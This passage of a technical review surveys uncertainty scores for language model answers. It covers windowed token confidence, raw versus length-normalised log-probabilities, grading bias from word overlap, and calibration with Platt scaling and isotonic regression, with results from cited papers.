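- the mean of the lowest tenth of windows
- the last 2,048 tokens, called the tail

The tail can matter because the final steps lead directly to the answer. The lowest window has the same problem as the minimum, but in a milder form, because a longer text has more windows and so more chances of a low one. The mean of the lowest tenth is less affected because it covers more windows as the text grows.

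At each position in a window, Fu and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens and reverse the sign, rather than using the log-probability of the written token. Higher values mean more confidence, because when one token has most of the probability, the others have tiny probabilities. With four candidates, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.46, while four equal probabilities give 1.39.

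They used these scores to combine many answers to the same question. Each model wrote 4,096 reasoning texts per problem, and each trial drew 512 of them. In the plain version, the most common answer won. In the weighted version, they kept only the texts with the highest confidence and weighted each vote by its confidence. The table shows accuracy when they kept the top tenth, for two models on two sets of competition maths problems, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

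| Model and problems | Majority vote | Lowest tenth of windows | Tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 82.3% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 69.6% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 97.0% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 92.9% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Over all 14 combinations of model and question set, accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 points with the tail and 1.3 with the lowest tenth of windows. Most of the gain came from DeepSeek-8B. The tail lowered accuracy in 3 combinations and the lowest tenth of windows in 5. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to models that were confident in wrong answers. They suggest keeping 90% of the texts as a safer setting, although this removed most of the gain.

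These results don't show that windows are better than a plain average. The main comparison uses the plain average only to weight votes, not to discard texts, and it performed almost exactly like a majority vote. The gain could therefore come from discarding 90% of the texts, regardless of the score used to choose them. The paper's plots for the HMMT problems are more direct evidence, because the windowed scores separated right from wrong texts more clearly than the plain average did. But the plots pool 30 problems, so some of the separation may be between easy and hard problems.

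The clearer advantage of a windowed score is that it saves computation. The score is available while the model is still writing, so software can stop a text as soon as the score drops too low. Fu and colleagues set the threshold from 16 complete texts per problem and stopped sampling once the answers largely agreed. With the strict threshold, this cut the number of generated tokens by 44% to 85% compared with a majority vote over 512 texts, and changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +7.8 points. The method needs only the log-probabilities of the leading candidates at each step, without labels or a second model.

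The tail score needs a suitable window size. If a text has fewer than 2,048 tokens, the tail is the whole text, so the score is the plain average again. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) reduces the window to 64 tokens because its problems need less reasoning. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) varies the window size for the lowest-tenth score and finds that score more sensitive to such choices than an estimator trained on the whole sequence of confidence values. It also finds that the score captures only part of the information about correctness in that sequence.

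### What the corrections cost

The table lists what each method requires and its average gain over a plain average. The gains come from different models and tasks, and PRR and AUROC use different scales, so the rows show only the rough size of each gain. The table omits windowed scores because the experiments don't isolate their gain.

| Correction | What it needs | Gain over a plain average |
| --- | --- | --- |
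| Regression, translation | Unlabelled responses from the same model and task | 0.02 to 0.05 PRR |
| Regression, maths | The same, with labels | 0.09 PRR |
| TokenSAR | One run of a 355-million-parameter model per token | 0.003 to 0.034 AUROC |
| MARS | One run of a trained 110-million-parameter model | 0.028 AUROC |
| Contextualized Sequence Likelihood | 1,000 graded answers, one further run and access to attention | 0.023 AUROC |

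Regression on unlabelled responses is the easiest to justify because fitting a line takes almost no computation. But it is only safe when quality doesn't depend on length, and checking that takes some labels. A developer who can read the whole next-token distribution could also start with mean token entropy, which had a PRR 0.03 above the average in the Llama translation tests under COMET, before any correction.

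TokenSAR is harder to recommend because it needs more computation as responses get longer, and simpler scores perform nearly as well. MARS needs little computation once it has been trained, but its gains on WebQA and the medical questions suggest that the weighting model may need retraining for a new subject.

Contextualized Sequence Likelihood has more consistent gains, but a developer with 1,000 graded answers could instead train a classifier on the model's internal state. In the gate experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, such a classifier beat the average log-probability by 0.08 AUROC. That is more than the average gain of any weighting method here, although it comes from one small model on a different set of questions.

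## Whether normalisation helps to detect wrong answers

Experiments that compare raw and length-normalised scores give conflicting results. Dividing by length makes the score much worse at detecting wrong solutions to maths problems, hardly matters for short answers, and seems to help a little with translations. One reason is that longer responses are more often wrong in some tasks but not in others. Another is that some grading methods mark correct long answers as wrong, which makes any score that penalises length look better than it is.

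### Maths problems

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison in *TokUR*. They had two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, solve three sets of problems step by step with greedy decoding: 500 competition problems (MATH500), 1,300 grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 5,000 hard problems from various sources (DeepScaleR). They counted a solution as right if its final answer equalled the reference answer as a number or a formula. The table gives AUROC. The raw score is the sequence log-probability, and "length alone" ranks solutions only by length, with shorter ones treated as more confident.

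| Model and score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B, raw score | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama 1B, average log-probability | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Llama 1B, length alone | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Llama 8B, raw score | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Llama 8B, average log-probability | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The raw score did better than the average in all six comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.08 on GSM8K and by 0.24 to 0.32 on the two harder sets, where the average was little better than guessing. The larger model solved 48.6% of the MATH500 problems. Of the half of its solutions with the highest raw scores, 72.3% were right, compared with 51.1% of the half with the highest averages.

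Much of the raw score's advantage comes from length. With the smaller model, length alone beat the average on MATH500 and DeepScaleR, though not on GSM8K. But the raw score beat length alone by 0.03 to 0.08, so the token probabilities add some information.

A sum makes sense here because the chance that a whole solution is right is a product over its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of being right, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. A 4-step solution is then right 81% of the time and a 12-step solution only 54%. Averaging over steps would give both solutions the same score.

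Length also reflects difficulty, since hard problems tend to need longer solutions, and these tests pool all the problems in a set. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by sorting 5,500 problems into 11 levels, based on how many of ten attempts another model had failed. Within every level, a summed uncertainty score separated the smaller Llama model's right solutions from its wrong ones better than chance, though generally less well on harder problems.

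Summing makes some scores worse. Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from one that makes all tokens equally likely. On MATH500 with the smaller model, its AUROC was 0.71 when averaged over tokens but 0.24 when summed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect of normalisation depends on the method, but the sign of the terms seems to explain most of this result. Each token adds a positive amount to self-certainty, so summing gives longer solutions higher confidence. Log-probabilities are negative, so each token lowers the raw score instead. Reversing the summed self-certainty score would raise its AUROC to 0.76, the same as length alone.

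The choice between sums and averages also accounts for most of the advantage reported for TokUR. The method makes small random changes to the model's weights, measures the uncertainty of each next-token distribution, and sums these uncertainties over the tokens. In the main results for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH500, this sum has an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.55 for the average log-probability. The sum of log-probabilities, which appears only in an appendix, reaches 0.81 without any changes to the weights. Across both models and all three datasets, TokUR's total uncertainty scores only about 0.01 higher than the sum of log-probabilities.

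Results on logic puzzles probably reflect the same effect. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.45 on zebra puzzles, which ask who owns what, given a list of clues, and 0.39 on a leg-counting task. TokUR's summed entropy had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.70 on the same tasks. On MATH500, TokUR's entropy was no better than ordinary token entropy when both were averaged (0.57 each), so the gap on the puzzles is more likely to come from summing than from TokUR's changes to the weights.

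### Short answers and scores based on several samples

For short answers, normalising made little difference in Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*. Their score estimates the uncertainty of models that answer questions about images, sound or video. It samples several answers and adds two parts:

- how far apart the answers lie in the model's internal representation of their meaning
- the average of 1 − p over the answers, where p is the sequence probability

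Replacing p with the geometric-mean token probability changed the mean AUROC across five sets of questions about images from 0.810 to 0.805, and neither version was ahead by more than 0.010 on any set. Because the replacement changes only the second part of the score, this result is weak evidence of how the two probabilities would compare on their own.

Lau and colleagues recommend the geometric mean for long answers, because raw probabilities become vanishingly small. At 0.21 nats per token, the rate Yang and colleagues measured for one reasoning model, a 1,740-token answer would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁹. For practically every long answer, 1 − p is then 1, and the second part of the score no longer distinguishes between them. This problem comes from using 1 − p, and taking the logarithm of p would also avoid it, without dividing by length.

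Their results for long answers don't show whether dividing by length improves the ranking, because the experiment didn't include the raw score for comparison. With a reasoning model that wrote 1,740 tokens on average, the normalised score had an AUROC of 0.745 on one question set and 0.740 on another. A baseline that uses the spread of the sampled answers but not their probabilities reached 0.724 and 0.725, so the token probabilities may have contributed little here, whether normalised or not.

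Normalising seems more useful in semantic entropy, which combines the probabilities of several sampled answers. The table shows how often each version was among the best three scores in the question-answering tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues:

| Score | Raw | Length-normalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability of one response | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 56.2% |

They conclude that length normalisation is harmful in practically all their settings. The exception is a test of whether uncertainty rises when they shuffle the words of a passage. The first row of the table fits this conclusion, but the second contradicts it. In the experiments by Aichberger and colleagues, semantic entropy also did slightly better with normalisation, but the raw G-NLL had the highest average of all the scores.

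A likely reason is that raw probabilities give almost all the weight to one sample. If one sampled answer has a log-probability of −3 and another has −10, the first gets 99.9% of their combined probability. The entropy is then close to zero even if the two answers contradict each other. Normalised probabilities are much closer together, so both meanings contribute to the entropy. This advantage doesn't depend on how well length predicts errors, and it doesn't apply to the score of a single response.

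### Outputs from several tasks

The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues covers question answering, maths, translation and summarisation. For two models trained only to predict text, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, it groups the outputs by length and gives the PRR for each group. The quality measure is AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether two texts agree.

| Length in characters | 1–2 | 3–6 | 7–24 | 25–85 | 86–138 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
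| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Average log-probability | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The two scores are within 0.04 of each other in most groups, as expected when a group's outputs have similar lengths. The raw score is clearly better between 86 and 210 characters. Reference translations and summaries in the benchmark average 30 to 34 tokens, so many outputs in this range are probably translations or summaries. This result counts somewhat against the view that averaging suits translation. However, the groups mix tasks, and a score can raise its PRR by separating a task with high quality ratings from one with low ratings.

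The longest group should contain most of the maths solutions, whose references average 129 tokens, but the raw score has no advantage there. This doesn't directly contradict the TokUR results, because AlignScore compares texts rather than checking a final answer, and the group also contains other tasks. The table is therefore weak evidence for either score.

The benchmark also compares the scores on single claims within biographies. The raw version multiplies the probabilities of the claim's tokens, and the normalised version averages their logarithms. GPT-4 labelled the claims, and it agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of English claims and 89% in the other three languages.

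| Language and model | Raw score, AUROC | Average, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| English, Jais 13B | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The raw score does better in four of the five cases, but the margins of error are 0.01 to 0.03, so only the difference for Russian is clear. A claim is false if any part of it is false, which may favour the product for the same reason as in multi-step maths.

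### How grading by word overlap favours short answers

Researchers usually use a program to label each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that AUROC becomes systematically wrong if both the errors in these labels and the confidence score depend on the answer's length.

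Word overlap is the simplest case. A common measure, F1, combines precision, the share of the answer's words that match the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The bias then arises in four steps:

1. References in question sets are often only a word or two long. A correct answer of n words that contains a one-word reference has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/n, so its F1 is 2/(n + 1).
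2. AUROC needs a yes or no, so researchers set a threshold. At 0.5, every answer of more than three words is wrong. At 0.3 the limit is five words, and at 0.1 it is 19.
3. The raw score is also lower for longer answers.
4. Many of the right answers that the program marks as wrong therefore have low raw scores, and AUROC counts this as successful error detection.

The example below uses four questions about capital cities and a threshold of 0.3. The scores are invented, except those for the sentence about Canberra, which come from the running example.

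| Answer | Truth | F1 | Label | Raw score | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Ottawa" (Canada) | right | 1.00 | right | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| "Istanbul" (Turkey) | wrong | 0 | wrong | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | right | 0.29 | wrong | −1.47 | −0.18 |
| "The capital of Morocco is Casablanca." | wrong | 0 | wrong | −3.20 | −0.40 |

One wrong label, for the sentence about Canberra, is enough to reverse the comparison:

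| Score | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with word-overlap labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Average log-probability | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Length alone | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The average separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it looks like the worst of the three scores when answers are labelled by word overlap. Those labels also make length look like a good score, although length carries no information about correctness here, since one short answer and one long answer are right.

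Random labelling errors don't have this effect. Write a for the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b for the share of those marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the confidence score, the formula in Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. All AUROC values move towards 0.5 but keep their order as long as a + b is greater than 1. When the errors are related to the score, the shift is different for each score, and testing on more questions doesn't remove it.

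Length is only one factor that can affect both a confidence score and a grader's judgement. Rare words in an answer can lower both its probability and its overlap with the reference. If the same language model judges the answers and helps to compute the confidence score, its biases could also affect both.

### Checking the graders against people

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty scores, plus answer length alone as a baseline, under seven grading methods. They used four question sets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models had to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", so correct answers were usually much longer than the reference answers.

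Four people each judged 450 of the answers. They agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 to 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

| Grading method | Agreement with people (kappa) |
| --- | --- |
| Language model as a judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80–0.85 |
| AlignScore | 0.82–0.87 |
| Word overlap, recall only | 0.71–0.75 |
| Word overlap, F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
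| Word overlap, F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| Word overlap, F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 |

The word-overlap rows use ROUGE-L, which counts matching words in the same order. At a threshold of 0.5, its labels agree with human judgements no better than chance, because almost no answer written as a full sentence passes. Using recall alone avoids the penalty for length, but a model could then pass by listing several possible answers.

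Changing the grading method changed which confidence scores looked best. Length alone was competitive under the word-overlap methods but came last under the language-model judge. The rank correlations below, which can range from −1 to 1, help explain why. Higher scores mean more confidence. The word-overlap column uses ROUGE-1, a version of F1 that ignores word order, with a threshold of 0.1.

| Score | Answer length | Word-overlap label | Judge's label |
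| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length alone, shorter is more confident | −1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Raw score | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average log-probability | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Semantic entropy, raw | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Classifier trained on word-overlap labels | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Classifier trained on the judge's labels | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

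When answers are graded by word overlap, the raw score looks far better than the average, but it does no better than length alone. When the judge grades them, the average is slightly ahead, although the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 is small and both figures are rounded. Training can build the same bias into classifiers that read the model's internal state. The one trained on word-overlap labels mostly learned to prefer short answers.

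Ielanskyi and colleagues also used language models as graders, but length alone did fairly well in their tests, which is hard to reconcile with its last place here. The answer format may explain the difference, because length can't indicate much about a question's difficulty when every answer has to be one brief sentence. The two papers also used different models and summarised their results differently.

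Language-model judges are not perfectly reliable either. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04. Averaging over several judges and prompts reduces this deviation, with little further gain after about ten. Many of the differences between raw and normalised scores are smaller than 0.04, including all those in UMPIRE.

### Earlier results that depend on the grading

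The results most in doubt are those where a raw score beat a normalised one on sentence-length answers graded by word overlap. Santilli and colleagues suspect that this grading inflated the ranking of sequence probability in the first LM-Polygraph paper, from 2023. Duan and colleagues also graded by word overlap, which may account for some of the raw sum's lead over the average in one of their two comparisons. It can't explain the result of the other, where the average was ahead.

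G-NLL's lead is less affected, because it also held when a language model judged the answers. The problem can also favour normalised scores, and may have done so when Malinin and Gales graded transcripts by errors per word.

The maths results in TokUR don't have this problem, because checking a final answer doesn't depend on the length of the solution. The newer LM-Polygraph results rely mainly on AlignScore, which was almost unrelated to length in one-sentence answers (a correlation of −0.1). The same may not be true of translations and summaries, which Santilli and colleagues did not test.

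### When to normalise

In most of the single-response results, dividing by length hurts detection when length predicts errors and can help when it doesn't. When lengths vary a lot, the raw score ranks responses largely by length. The table compares the main cases. Its translation row comes from the UNCERTAINTY-LINE experiments, which used COMET for grading.

| Task | Are longer responses worse? | Raw score | Average | Measure |
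| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition maths, Llama 1B | Yes, clearly | 0.79 | 0.55 | AUROC |
| One-sentence answers, four models | No | 0.1 | 0.2 | Correlation with judge |
| Translation into and from English, Llama 8B | Hardly | 0.37 | 0.41 | PRR |

The rule is well supported for maths. The differences are large, they appear in both models on all three problem sets, and the grading is sound. But the two models are small and belong to the same family. For reasoning models, Braun and colleagues found that wrong responses tended to be longer, so averaging probably discards useful information there too, though their results don't show how much.

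The case for normalising is weaker in translation. The gain of 0.04 is modest, and the raw score does better in the LM-Polygraph groups that probably contain many translations. Malinin and Gales found a larger gain, but their grading method may have favoured normalisation. For one-sentence answers, both scores are poor, which matters more than the choice between them.

A developer can check which case applies by grading a few hundred responses, with a method that doesn't depend on length, and computing the AUROC of length alone. If it is near 0.5, the average is the safer choice. If it is well above 0.5, the raw score will probably do better, but it fixes the weight given to length in advance. A score that takes the average and the length as separate inputs allows that weight to be fitted to the data instead.

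Any benefit from length depends on how the model writes. If a developer prompts for brief solutions, or switches to a model that explains every step, the lengths change even if the answers are equally reliable. The benefit may also disappear when a system chooses among several solutions to the same problem, because length then no longer shows which problems are hard. Zhang and colleagues used summed scores to detect wrong solutions but divided by length when they weighted the votes of up to 512 solutions to one problem.

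## Turning a score into a probability of being right

A developer who wants to tell users that an answer is 80% likely to be right needs a calibrated number, and neither the sequence probability nor the geometric-mean token probability is calibrated.

The sequence probability approaches zero for any long answer, right or wrong. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) had up to 20 models answer science and maths questions at length. Answers averaged 286 tokens on one question set and 2,403 on another. A related score, the product of each token's confidence value, was close to zero for all the long answers, so it could not be used to tell which were right.

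The geometric mean, by contrast, can stay high even when the answer is wrong, because routine tokens raise it. The sentence about Sydney, for example, scored 0.73.

### Fitting a map from score to accuracy

The remedy is to measure how often answers with a given score are right:

1. Collect a few hundred answers from the model, with the task and prompt in question, and grade them.
2. Use some of them to fit a function from the score to the share of right answers.
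3. Test the function on the remaining answers.
4. Choose the probability above which the system answers without a reviewer.

Platt scaling, the most common method, fits a logistic function:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score

A logistic map sets the log-odds of being right to a + b × score, with a and b chosen to make the observed grades most likely. If b is positive, the map keeps the order of the answers, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of being right never falls as the score rises. If four equal groups of answers, from lowest to highest score, are 40%, 60%, 50% and 80% right, it gives the middle two groups the same probability, 55%. It can fit shapes that a logistic function can't, but it can also fit noise, so it needs more graded answers.

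The costs of errors and reviews determine the threshold for accepting an answer without a review. Suppose a wrong answer costs €10, and a review costs €3 and always finds the right answer. If p is the estimated probability that the model's answer is right, accepting it without a review has an expected cost of €10 × (1 − p), which is lower than €3 when p is above 0.70. This calculation gives the right threshold only if p is calibrated.

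### One map for all lengths

In an invented example, a developer grades 800 answers. Half have 20 tokens and half have 200, and each answer has a geometric mean token probability of either 0.90 or 0.80.

| Geometric mean | Short answers right | Long answers right | All answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| 0.80 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

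A logistic map that uses only the average log-probability gives a probability of 0.75 for the first row and 0.60 for the second. Both match the last column exactly, so a test that ignored length would show no error. But the map's probabilities are too low for short answers and too high for long ones, by 15 to 20 points in each case. With a threshold of 0.70, the system accepts the 400 answers in the first row, of which 100 are wrong. It also sends 200 short answers to a reviewer, although 80% of them are right.

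Adding the number of tokens, n, as a second input gives this fit:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 3.12 + 6.89 × average log-probability − 0.01 × n

For a short answer with a geometric mean of 0.90, the right side is 3.12 − 0.73 − 0.20 = 2.19, so p is 0.90. The other three groups get 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, as in the table. The same threshold now accepts the 400 short answers, and only 60 of them are wrong.

If the developer uses the sequence log-probability instead of the per-token average, the length term works like the constant reward for each token used in translation, except that the developer fits its size to the graded answers.

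The fit is exact here because length changes the log-odds by the same amount in both rows. Real data may need a curve, or separate maps for different lengths. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) similarly fits a separate logistic map to each cluster of samples, because using a single map assumes that calibration errors are uniform across the task. However, each map is then fitted to fewer answers. An observed accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 200 answers and 9 with 20.

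### Testing the map

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. In the example, always stating the overall accuracy of 67.5% gives a Brier score of 0.219. The map without length gives 0.214, and the map with length gives 0.183.

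A skill score measures the relative improvement over always giving the overall accuracy as the probability of being right. It is 0.03 without length and 0.17 with it. For comparison, *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) cites a skill score of about 0.13 for the website 538's forecasts of World Cup matches.

Another common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated probability and averages the gaps between probability and accuracy, but it can be low even for a useless score. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) scored lines of generated code by their lowest token probability. The unscaled score had a skill of −0.34, so it was worse than always stating the overall accuracy. Platt scaling made the calibration error low only because nearly all the rescaled probabilities were close to the overall accuracy, and the skill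 remained poor.

### Calibrated scores in practice

*TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared scores after fitting each one to correctness on held-out answers. The table gives Brier scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reading comprehension in several languages (MLQA), elementary maths (SVAMP), trivia, and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Score after calibration | MLQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
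| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.174 | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.093 | 0.149 |
| Average log-probability | 0.226 | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.094 | 0.178 |
| TRACE+ | 0.173 | 0.124 | 0.160 | 0.091 | 0.137 |

The choice of score still matters after calibration, because no map from the average log-probability alone can recover the length information that averaging removed. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* found that the minimum, arithmetic mean and geometric mean were practically equivalent after rescaling, but it didn't include the sum in that comparison.

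TRACE+ is a logistic map with several inputs, including length, the entropy of early tokens and of the whole answer, and how entropy changes over the course of the answer. Without length, its average Brier score rises from 0.137 to 0.151, slightly worse than the sequence log-probability alone. The other inputs help too, since TRACE+ had the lowest Brier score within each of three length groups. The experiments don't include the simplest combination, average log-probability plus length.

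The TruthfulQA column shows that a good Brier score can mean little. The model got only 86 of the 817 questions right, so giving every answer a 10.5% probability of being right yields a score of 0.094, almost as good as the best in the table.

Calibration may need only a small number of graded answers. When Xu and colleagues calibrated on 5% of the data, TRACE+ matched the Brier score of the best simpler method, and with 20% or more it had the best Brier score and AUROC.

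The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues compares four ways of turning an uncertainty score into a confidence between 0 and 1:

- Linear scaling gives the least confident calibration answer 0 and the most confident one 1.
- Quantile scaling gives the share of calibration answers that were less confident.
- Binning gives the average quality of the calibration answers in the same score range.
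- Isotonic regression fits average quality with a function that always rises with confidence.

Binning and isotonic regression had clearly lower squared errors than linear and quantile scaling for almost every score. This is unsurprising, because the two scaling methods use no information about quality. Even if 90% of answers are right, quantile scaling gives the median answer a confidence of about 0.5. Isotonic regression also keeps the answers in order, which binning may not, so it is the benchmark's recommended method.

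The comparison used AlignScore, so the confidence is an expected quality score, not a probability of being right. The researchers also fitted and tested the maps on all tasks together. A map could therefore do well overall but give confidences that are too high for some tasks and too low for others, as the single map in the example did for different lengths.

Calibration matters most when a system combines several scores. Suppose four independent steps each succeed 80% of the time, but the system gives each a 90% probability of success. Multiplying those probabilities gives a 66% chance that all four succeed, when the true chance is 41%. Custers and Aslansefat therefore pass each agent's geometric mean through a map fitted on validation runs before combining the results. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) also calibrates each model's confidence first.

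### How post-training changes the probabilities

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions, reason or give answers that people prefer. Post-training often makes the model's token probabilities less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces this finding to work from 2022 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which showed higher calibration error after post-training.

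Müller and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 test on base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers, using the probabilities of the labels A to D on multiple-choice questions. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one label for almost every question, though Mistral's did not. Among the reasoning models, GPT-OSS and Magistral settled on one option early and had similarly extreme probabilities, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and stayed about as well calibrated as their base models, or better. The developers' training methods are the likely cause of these differences, but the comparison can't establish this.

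Recalibration can't restore information that the scores no longer contain. Extreme scores can still be useful if their order is informative. If answers scored 0.9999 are right more often than answers scored 0.99, a logistic map on the log-odds can spread those scores out. Before fitting anything, a developer can compute AUROC to check how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested the probabilities of meanings instead of labels. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, while post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version trained only on example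 responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses made calibration much worse.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration in terms of the training objective. Suppose a base model gives its most probable meaning a 70% probability on questions where that meaning is right 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other meanings would improve its predictions of the training text, so training should remove the mismatch. For this to happen, the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide among meanings. Reasoning makes that difficult, and preference training has a different objective. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left, but they assume that training finds the improvements that are easy to learn.

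Their result doesn't mean that the probability of a single response is calibrated, even for a base model, because the probability of one meaning is split across many wordings. It also fits poorly with Müller and colleagues' finding that agreement among ten samples was well calibrated for instruction-tuned and reasoning models. One possible reason is that Müller and colleagues mainly summarise calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even if every confidence score is 20 points too high.

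Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers can also raise a model's confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition maths from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and cut its variance from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy improved, but the model became too confident in wrong answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

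How much training damages calibration depends on what it rewards. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's token-level confidence as the reward and improved calibration without lowering accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trained the relative probability of two reserved tokens to match correctness, which gives a confidence score that doesn't use the probability of the response.

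### Training likelihood to follow quality

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, changed the sequence probabilities themselves. Their method, SLiC, adds a training stage after ordinary fine-tuning. The model writes several candidates for each training input, and the method compares each one with the reference text using the model's internal representations. For a pair in which y₊ is closer to the reference than y₋, the most successful version minimises

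max(0, β − log p(y₊ | x) + log p(y₋ | x))

Suppose β is 1, the better candidate has a log-probability of −12, and the worse one has −10. The loss is then 3, and it reaches zero only when the better candidate is ahead by at least 1. A second term keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version.

The loss uses the summed log-probability without dividing by length, so training has to give a good long candidate a higher sum than a bad short one. Zhao and colleagues found that the trained models no longer needed length normalisation or a carefully chosen beam size. On four summarisation datasets, the loss raised an average word-overlap score by 4.3% relative to fine-tuning alone.

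"Calibrating" here means ranking candidates by quality, not estimating the probability that an answer is right. The loss depends only on differences between the log-probabilities of candidates for the same input, so adding the same amount to all of them would leave it unchanged. The loss therefore can't teach the model that a particular log-probability means an 80% chance of being right. A developer would still have to fit a mapping from log-probability to the probability of being right afterwards.

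### New tasks, prompts and models

A fitted map applies to the conditions under which the developer collected the answers. Xu and colleagues tested this by fitting TRACE+ on three tasks and applying it to the fourth. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Task | Map fitted on the same task | Map fitted on the other three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLQA | 0.173 | 0.347 |
| SVAMP | 0.124 | 0.140 |
| TriviaQA | 0.160 | 0.169 |
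| TruthfulQA | 0.091 | 0.212 |

On MLQA, the transferred map had a worse Brier score than always stating 50%, which scores 0.25. It still ranked answers about as well as the map fitted on MLQA, with an AUROC of 0.814 compared with 0.803. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor probabilities mainly to differences in how often the model is right on each task.

If overall accuracy has changed, the developer can correct the old map by multiplying its odds by the new overall odds of a right answer divided by the old ones. In the invented example, if accuracy fell from 67.5% to 30%, an answer's probability of being right would drop from 0.90 to 0.65. This correction assumes that right answers still have the same mix of scores and lengths as before, and that wrong answers do too. Otherwise, the developer has to fit the map again.

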